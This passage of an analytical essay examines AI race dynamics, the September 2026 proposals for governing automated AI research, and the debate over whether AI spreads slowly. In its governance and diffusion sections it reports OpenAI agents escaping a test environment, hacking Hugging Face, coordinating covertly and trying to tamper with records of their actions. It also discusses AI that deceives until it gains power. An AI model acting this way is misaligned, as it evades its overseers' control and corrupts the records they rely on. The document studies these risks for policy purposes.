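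Their full model includes the gap between the two states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A simplified version shows the role of beliefs. Take two evenly matched states. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, and if only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and catastrophe costs C. A mutual pause holds only if C is at least this large:

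| Believed risk of catastrophe from racing | C needed if the loser gets nothing | C needed if losing is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

For example, with a 15% risk and nothing for the loser, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so C must be at least 2.3 for pausing to be as good as racing. Governments that believe in a smaller prize or a larger risk find it easier to pause. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. But voters' fears matter only if leaders share them, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

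Some scholars doubt that the winner would gain so much. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race would not have to submit to the winner, and there would be little reason to race or attack. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was in danger might still act on that belief in a crisis.

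Sarah Kreps offers a reason to hurry. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, she thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development already leads companies to cut corners. Shortening the period of uncertainty is a benefit, but it also leaves less time to set up inspections, which would reduce uncertainty more safely.

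Inspectors also have to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman thought this would be fairly easy, because superintelligence would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is now the weakest part of their case, because the companies with the largest data centres sell general-purpose models to millions of customers and train stronger ones with the same staff and equipment. Inspectors looking for a superintelligence project would therefore see a lot of ordinary commercial activity.

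### Whether talk of a race creates one

If governments act on what they believe about the benefits and dangers of superintelligence, people who shape those beliefs bear some responsibility for the result. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. They argued that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages haste, makes cooperation harder and may start a real race.

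Securitisation theory, which the political scientists Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed in the 1990s, explains how such talk could have this effect. Securitisation means presenting an issue as an existential security threat that justifies exceptional measures. It succeeds when the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the threat is real. The audience then sees secrecy and emergency spending as reasonable and people who want ordinary debate as careless.

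Most agendas in this field warn that AI threatens humanity, which implies that rivals should cooperate, while Aschenbrenner and the Commission describe a threat to one country, which implies that it should win the race. Scholars call the first kind of claim macrosecuritisation, and Katzke and Futerman cite Nathan Sears's research on why such claims tend to fail when great powers are rivals. A government can read a warning to humanity about decisive leads and conclude only that it should gain such a lead first.

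*Superintelligence Strategy* warns of disaster for everyone but also recommends looking at AI "through a national security lens". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) describes a government rejecting caution on national security grounds. If American technological leadership is vital to national security, anyone who wants to slow AI down can seem to be endangering the country.

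Companies can use security arguments in the same way. Krasodomski (2026) responded to Anthropic's warning of September 2026 in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the London think tank Chatham House. He urged readers to take the warning seriously, but not to let it become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. That risk is real, since Anthropic has written that Chinese leadership in AI would be among the greatest threats to a successful transition. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked Washington to restrict new Chinese models, which compete with their own. Their commercial interest is a good reason to check their warnings against other evidence, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

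### What China appears to be doing

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

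In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used the announcement to argue against a unilateral American pause. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its plans are weak evidence of the Chinese government's plans.

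President Xi's statements combine caution with competition. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called in a Shanghai speech for AI to stay under human control. China also promoted WAICO, an international AI organisation that it wants as a counterweight to American influence over global norms. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, which suggests that China does not expect a lead of a few months to be decisive.

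None of this rules out a secret project, and China would have reason to hide one. But the public evidence fits a country competing for markets, influence and technology better than one racing for a single decisive advantage. China's aims could also change if its leaders came to believe the United States was racing. American rhetoric does reach Chinese readers. Huxiu called the Genesis Mission the Manhattan Project of the AI era, even though the mission mostly funds university science.

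### How much influence the research has had

Aschenbrenner set out to influence policy. Fortune (2025) compares his essay series with the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan warned American leaders about the Soviet threat. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, says that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before his series brought it into the mainstream. The Commission made its recommendation five months after the series appeared, but the timing does not show that the series caused it.

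The AI rivalry between the United States and China predates essays such as *Situational Awareness*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to China's 2017 AI plan and reports that American technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, he warned them about Chinese competition. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years before *Situational Awareness* was published. Commercial and military rivalry would probably have produced much of the race talk even if nobody had written about an intelligence explosion.

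American officials also seem to have adopted the language of this research without its central claim, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead. The government has allowed NVIDIA to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If it believed that claim, it would be unlikely to let its only serious rival buy the main input for superintelligence. The evidence therefore supports the modest charge that this research gave politicians and companies striking arguments for things they already wanted, but the stronger charge that it has caused or will cause an arms race is conjecture.

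The modest version of the charge still matters, because the language could shape policy in a later crisis. But researchers who kept quiet would leave governments unprepared. Officials who first heard of an intelligence explosion during one would have no inspectors, agreed limits or plan, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner feared. Rendall and colleagues note that governments are unlikely to attack over something they consider science fiction, so silence might briefly reduce the risk of war. They add that the same complacency leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. A trust dilemma also ends well only if both sides understand why racing is dangerous.

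Silence about an intelligence explosion would be hard to maintain anyway. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, and at first they mocked him. I. J. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and AI companies now discuss it openly.

What researchers say about the prize and the danger matters more. In the simplified model above, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, persuading governments that the loser gets nothing raises the necessary C from 1.3 to 2.3, which makes a pause harder. If governments already believe the loser gets nothing, persuading them that the risk is 15% rather than 5% lowers the necessary C from 9.0 to 2.3. Describing only the prize therefore encourages a race, but also making a convincing case for the danger can discourage one. Researchers should also explain that the size of the lead depends on uncertain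 quantities such as r, and on whether rivals can copy or steal what the leader has.

Governments can cooperate to some extent even if they disagree about whether they are racing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing alignment methods, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Safety would be harder to separate from usefulness in this case, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product and a better weapon.

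## The September 2026 proposals for governing automated AI research

The danger of a race depends partly on how close AI is to doing AI research by itself, and the competing companies hold most of the data on that. In September 2026, senior scientists from two of those companies and a group of academics asked governments to obtain the data and prepare for what they might find.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies will automate much more, possibly all, of their AI research within a few years, and that governments should prepare before they know whether an explosion will follow. The 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity,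 so the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth also took part, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

### How much AI research is already automated

Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A broader measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

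Such figures don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, projects would take 74% as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. The real gain at Anthropic could be larger, because AI also helps people with the tasks they still do themselves. But some of those tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

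Chan and colleagues also mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. It uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, counted in human working time. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI could complete eight-hour tasks in September 2026, seven doublings would bring that to 1,024 hours, or about six months of work, by June 2028. At the older pace, it would reach only 64 hours. The measure may also be becoming less useful. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

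METR has since looked for the effect on actual progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

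Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

At double the pace, a year's progress would still take six months, which is far from an intelligence explosion. But that may be enough to meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

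In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's earlier models, those of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A year's progress in five weeks

The most striking number in Chan and colleagues' paper is an estimate of what could happen after full automation. Within about a year and a half, AI might progress ten times as fast as today, so that a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Their supplementary calculation starts from this equation:

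dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research labour. As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, λ reflects the effect of extra labour and β reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas; r is the ratio λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. At the current pace, one doubling takes 4.5 months by a recent estimate. If the first doubling takes that long, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

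Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on full automation, on r staying at this level, and on neither computing power nor data running short. They report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for the three fields, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow down instead. Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for a fixed stock of chips would put all three central estimates below 1.

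The paper's value for λ, 1.40, is more doubtful than the paper suggests. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues note elsewhere that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 for that reason. With λ at 0.75 and r unchanged, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, and progress takes about two and a half years to become ten times as fast. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but governments would have an extra year to respond.

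In another respect the calculation is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI replaces human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that OpenAI stops serving customers and that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current models. Even a small fraction of that workforce would far outnumber the thousands of people now employed at the leading companies.

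Data could also become a limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can quickly check the answer. AI research often allows such checks, but biology often needs slow experiments, so an intelligence explosion might produce superhuman programmers long before superhuman biologists.

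The equation also leaves out the time needed to train each new model. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the time each pass through the feedback loop takes as pivotal but neglected. Ord finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

### What AI researchers disagree about

Many AI researchers took automated research seriously before most of this evidence existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), speaking to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others came from the wider industry and non-profits.

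Twenty of the 25 participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and many said it would amplify all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. As one PhD student pointed out, there is often no way to recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance.

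The participants also distrusted each other's incentives. One said that an academic who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and sceptics noted that companies need to impress investors. A researcher with experience inside a leading company replied that people there had seen earlier predictions of AI's limits proved wrong.

Evidence from the past year supports the company researchers' view on the first of the two skills, carrying out research. When AI could manage tasks of an hour or two, participants described 40-hour tasks as a future milestone. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. There is less evidence on ideas, although Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would succeed.

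The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. Ten participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One researcher identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted people's positions for the charts. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves. But according to its results section, half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, and a fifth expected public release.

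Their reasons are more useful than either count. Releasing such a system helps a company's competitors and uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. But a release also brings in revenue, which companies need to pay for the next model. If companies keep these systems secret, outsiders may not know that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Participants were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A precise threshold may miss the real danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. A threshold may also block useful work if governments set it too early, and it does nothing if they set it too late. Almost everyone favoured more transparency, including several people who opposed red lines.

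### Visibility into the companies

Transparency is also the first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities. Existing reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies should measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors on whether an explosion is likely, whether one has started, and whether people still oversee the research.

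The reports would include the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of efficiency gains, and how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. These numbers could settle some of the arguments about r. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other parameters combined. Companies also know how much they spend on chips for experiments, which outsiders have to guess.

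Governments could go further and require independent evaluators to test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies. The US nuclear regulator already has resident inspectors at power plants. METR's experience at Anthropic is an argument for putting such access into law, because Anthropic let the evaluators see a great deal but decided how much of the evidence others could see. A regulator could receive the confidential numbers without publishing them.

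### Steering an explosion and preparing for one

Chan and colleagues want governments to have ways to slow automated research if the evidence gets worse. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures such as monitoring, or cap how far capabilities can rise in a given period. GovAI's online summary, also titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this cap a "speed limit" and proposes an option to shut down risky experiments. Governments would also develop tools for verifying international agreements, and could require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks.

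Chan and colleagues justify isolation with the incident in which OpenAI's AI escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

A speed limit is an example of a rule that could be passed before an intelligence explosion but constrain progress only once one was under way. Suppose a government capped progress at twice its present pace. On the assumptions behind the five-week estimate, the cap would start to constrain progress nine or ten months after full automation. If r were below 1, it would never do so, so passing it in advance would do little harm. But a regulator would need to measure progress much better than anyone can now. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 means that Anthropic could be moving at well below or well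 above twice its old pace.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research by using it against every company except a favourite. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes such abuse easy to imagine. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated research.

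The remaining priority is to prepare society. Governments would write emergency plans, adopt AI safely and make sure it follows the law when they use it. Citizens would get AI tools to detect and contest the misuse of government AI. Chan and colleagues stress protection against biological attacks because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

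Most of these measures would be worth something without an explosion:

| Measure | Value if AI keeps improving at an ordinary pace |
|---|---|
| Reports on automation and progress | Would show that no explosion is under way, and reveal safety incidents |
| Auditors inside companies | Could check security and safety at any speed |
| Isolated networks | Would contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face |
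| Support for alignment and medical research | Useful in any case |
| Defences against biological attacks | Useful in any case |
| Lawful government AI, and tools for citizens | Useful wherever governments use AI |
| Emergency plans and war games | Partly useful, for example in a large cyberattack |
| Tools to verify a pacing agreement | Little, unless governments want to limit AI for another reason |
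| Speed limit on capabilities | Almost none |
| Rules for deterring a rival's automated research | Almost none |

The measures whose value depends on an explosion are therefore mostly those for slowing one down. Governments can draft them now at modest cost, but using them would be expensive, and the decision to use them should depend on the reports. So visibility is the best place to start, even for an official who thinks an explosion is unlikely.

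### The proposals to pace development

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already urged the American government to support international work on tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatories could want the ability to slow development without believing it was time to do so.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei set out what a law might contain. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help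 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan is far more limited than the halt that MIRI wants.

The waiting period directly affects the quantity Ord thinks is neglected. Even if every other step took no time, a company could complete the loop at most four times a year with a 90-day wait, or six times with a 60-day wait. If each new model doubled the quality of AI software, quality could improve up to 16-fold a year with the 90-day wait or 64-fold with the 60-day wait, compared with about sixfold at the 4.5-month doubling time in the five-week estimate. Under that estimate's assumptions, a 90-day wait would start to slow progress at the third doubling, and a 60-day wait one or two doublings later.

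A company could get around the rule by making each jump larger, or by improving the tools and instructions around an existing model. The law would therefore need to define "much stronger", and regulators would have to watch for gains between models.

Amodei also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. A two-week wait would still allow up to 26 rounds a year of AI models helping to build their successors, so it would do little to restrain a full intelligence explosion.

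In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors can keep training. The estimate is a good reason not to rely on one company's restraint to gain time. The delay could still be useful, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft, and better alignment methods developed during the delay would still help after training resumed.

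### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules meant to control an industry end up serving the companies in it. Large companies can afford testing and risk assessments more easily than start-ups, and a government that can block training could stop a newcomer from catching up. Anthropic would benefit from that, whatever Amodei's motives.

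The reply is that governments can design the rules to burden the leading companies most. The proposed wait before using a much stronger model would do this, because competitors could use the time to catch up. Chan and colleagues would place the strictest reporting and auditing duties on companies whose systems lead in AI research or exceed some level of capability. Their support also shows that chief executives aren't the only people calling for oversight, though two of the companies that would face these rules employ some of the paper's authors.

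Those two ways of choosing companies would have different effects on competition. A duty that applies only to the leaders cannot shut out newcomers, but it would let a follower reach the same dangerous capability later without the same checks. A duty that applies at a fixed level of capability would hold followers to the same checks, but smaller companies would eventually bear the full cost of complying, after the leaders had learned how. Lawmakers could use both, with waiting periods only for the leaders and safety tests for every company whose models reach the fixed level.

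## The objection that AI spreads too slowly for these agendas

The September proposals would control how fast AI companies improve their models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it matters more how fast everyone else puts those models to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves very quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to spread as those did, gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt. The agendas that start from an intelligence explosion assume that there won't be enough time to adapt.

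### Why powerful technologies spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both of these from diffusion, the spread of products into actual use. Narayanan's World Bank presentation of the argument splits diffusion in two, which gives four stages:

| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Shortage of chips, too little exploration of unfashionable ideas |
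| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between passing a test and working reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws and social norms |

A breakthrough in methods does not by itself speed up the later stages. The main historical example is electricity, whose effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little at first. The large gains came only after they had learned by experiment to rearrange their factories around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people.

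Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the danger of more complex models with a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases.

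AI also needs practice in the real world. AlphaZero learned to play games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. This is a good answer for driving, but it works less well for medicine, where even a perfect learner must wait to see what a drug does to patients.

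### Resilience as a rival research programme

Many of these agendas try to limit who can build or use the most powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this non-proliferation and expect it to fail, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. It could also make society more fragile, because if thousands of services depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

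This leads to different research questions. MIRI's researchers ask where the world's AI chips are, and Forethought asks which decisions governments must make before an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how criminals actually use AI, how many hours people spend using it and on which tasks, and which rules or habits delay useful products.

They also refuse to choose policies by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its severity, because they see no similar past events or precise models from which to derive the probability. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. That would rule out much of the arithmetic behind the case for a halt. But a government still has to decide whether to allow the next large training run, and it cannot do so without judging the risk.

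Kapoor and Narayanan describe the programme in more detail in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Experts would use AI to look for weak points in schools, hospitals and power grids. Companies would screen orders for synthetic biology products, and governments would track access to dangerous materials. These defences work against any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect them because resilience requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to act together, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that there is plenty of concrete discussion about building and aligning powerful AI, but little about preparing society to absorb it.

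Their most encouraging precedent is software security. For years, automated tools have found flaws at a scale no human can match. Because the tools were free, defenders could use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The internet's early years were still painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Slow diffusion would make resilience harder to build, though. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A hospital that wants to defend itself has to find the money, train its staff and replace old systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect these steps to be slow. Their theory therefore suggests that attackers will often be ready first. That is a reason to start early on resilience and also to delay the release of some dangerous capabilities. They accept that such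 delays might help in the short run.

They see little lasting value in such delays because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If AI improves at an ordinary pace, a few months may not be worth much political effort. In an intelligence explosion, those months could bring years' worth of progress. So their estimate of what non-proliferation can achieve depends partly on rejecting the premise of an intelligence explosion.

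### The revised position of November 2026

Automated AI research was a small part of the original argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence and thought the field was nowhere close to it anyway.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the subject much more attention. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They have also founded a research organisation, STABL, whose first agenda item is how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research.

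Kapoor and colleagues still deny that AI will transform society as fast as the technology improves. They reject the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the opposite belief, that society should protect its existing institutions from disruption. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to find out whether computer simulations or different regulations could make the trials faster. If they succeed, AI will spread faster than the original essay predicted.

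Their other main doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers shows that AI can do open-ended research. Kapoor's team gave an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors scored the results two and one out of six, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report from *Nature*'s publisher. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it committed to hypotheses too early and did not go back when a method failed.

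Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but a separate test supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that AI agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a training technique that human researchers had recently invented. On more routine work, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So the gap between carrying out research and choosing its direction is real, but these tests cannot show how long it will last.

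### Which dangers need AI to spread

The AI Futures Project's most important reply is that its scenario depends mainly on three adopters: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI. Evidence from hospitals and factories does not show that such a company would take decades to adopt its own product, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. How much slow diffusion matters therefore depends on who would have to use the AI:

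| Development | Who has to adopt AI | Effect of slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | AI companies | Almost none |
| Attack by criminals or terrorists | The attackers | Little on attackers, but it delays defenders |
| Loss of control | AI companies at first | Little at the start, more if the AI needs control of physical industry |
| Coup through exclusive access to AI | A small group | Could make it easier |
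| Coup with automated forces | An army or a bureaucracy | A long delay |
| A century of technology in a decade | Laboratories, factories and ordinary firms | A long delay |

Slow diffusion could help a small group that wants to seize power. Suppose an AI company's internal models are three months ahead of those it sells, but the courts, newspapers and ministries most likely to resist a coup use AI that is three years old. A group using the internal models would then have a three-year advantage over them. Faster adoption by those institutions would narrow the gap.

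Loss of control is a harder case for this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. This argument is persuasive about AI that makes crude mistakes, but not about AI that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

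They also pay too little attention to the power AI can have inside the company that built it. A system that helps train its successors has an important job before any outside customer adopts it. OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face, though no one there had chosen to use them. However, a misaligned AI would eventually need power stations, chip factories and repair crews to keep control of the world. As long as humans operate these, they have some means of resisting it.

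### Where the objection still applies

The objection is strongest against the forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and eight to test. An AI that designed it overnight would cut the total time by only a third. It could also design ten drugs at once, but testing them would still take eight years and would require ten times as many patients. AI can therefore produce a huge number of inventions long before anyone knows which of them work.

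Factories would be slow to change too. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where robots and refitted factories are needed, but expects technical and bureaucratic help from AI to overcome them. The history of electricity suggests that installing robots in an old factory may achieve little until managers reorganise the work. A government or company that built new factories around robots could avoid some of that delay, but it would still need land, power and machinery.

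It is less clear how slowly AI would spread through armies, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. This is a serious gap when people use their argument against research on coups or arms races. The AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But automating an army would also require commanders to buy and test robots, retrain soldiers and change how orders are given. Software for planning and intelligence can spread much sooner, as the American military's reliance on Claude showed, so a leader could gain a superhuman AI strategist well before an obedient robot force.

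Government procurement is slow in most other areas. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Hasty purchases can also backfire, as when New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. Slow procurement would delay a ruler who wanted to replace civil servants with AI, but it would also delay the forecasting and negotiating tools that Forethought wants officials to have. However, civil servants do not always wait for official systems. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

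The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligence to remove some of these delays, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design. Whether a delay can be removed depends on its type. A government can quickly waive a permit requirement if someone persuades it to, but persuasion cannot shorten a cancer trial that has to wait for tumours to grow.

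### What the adoption figures show

The two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious hospitals, determine how fast AI spreads.

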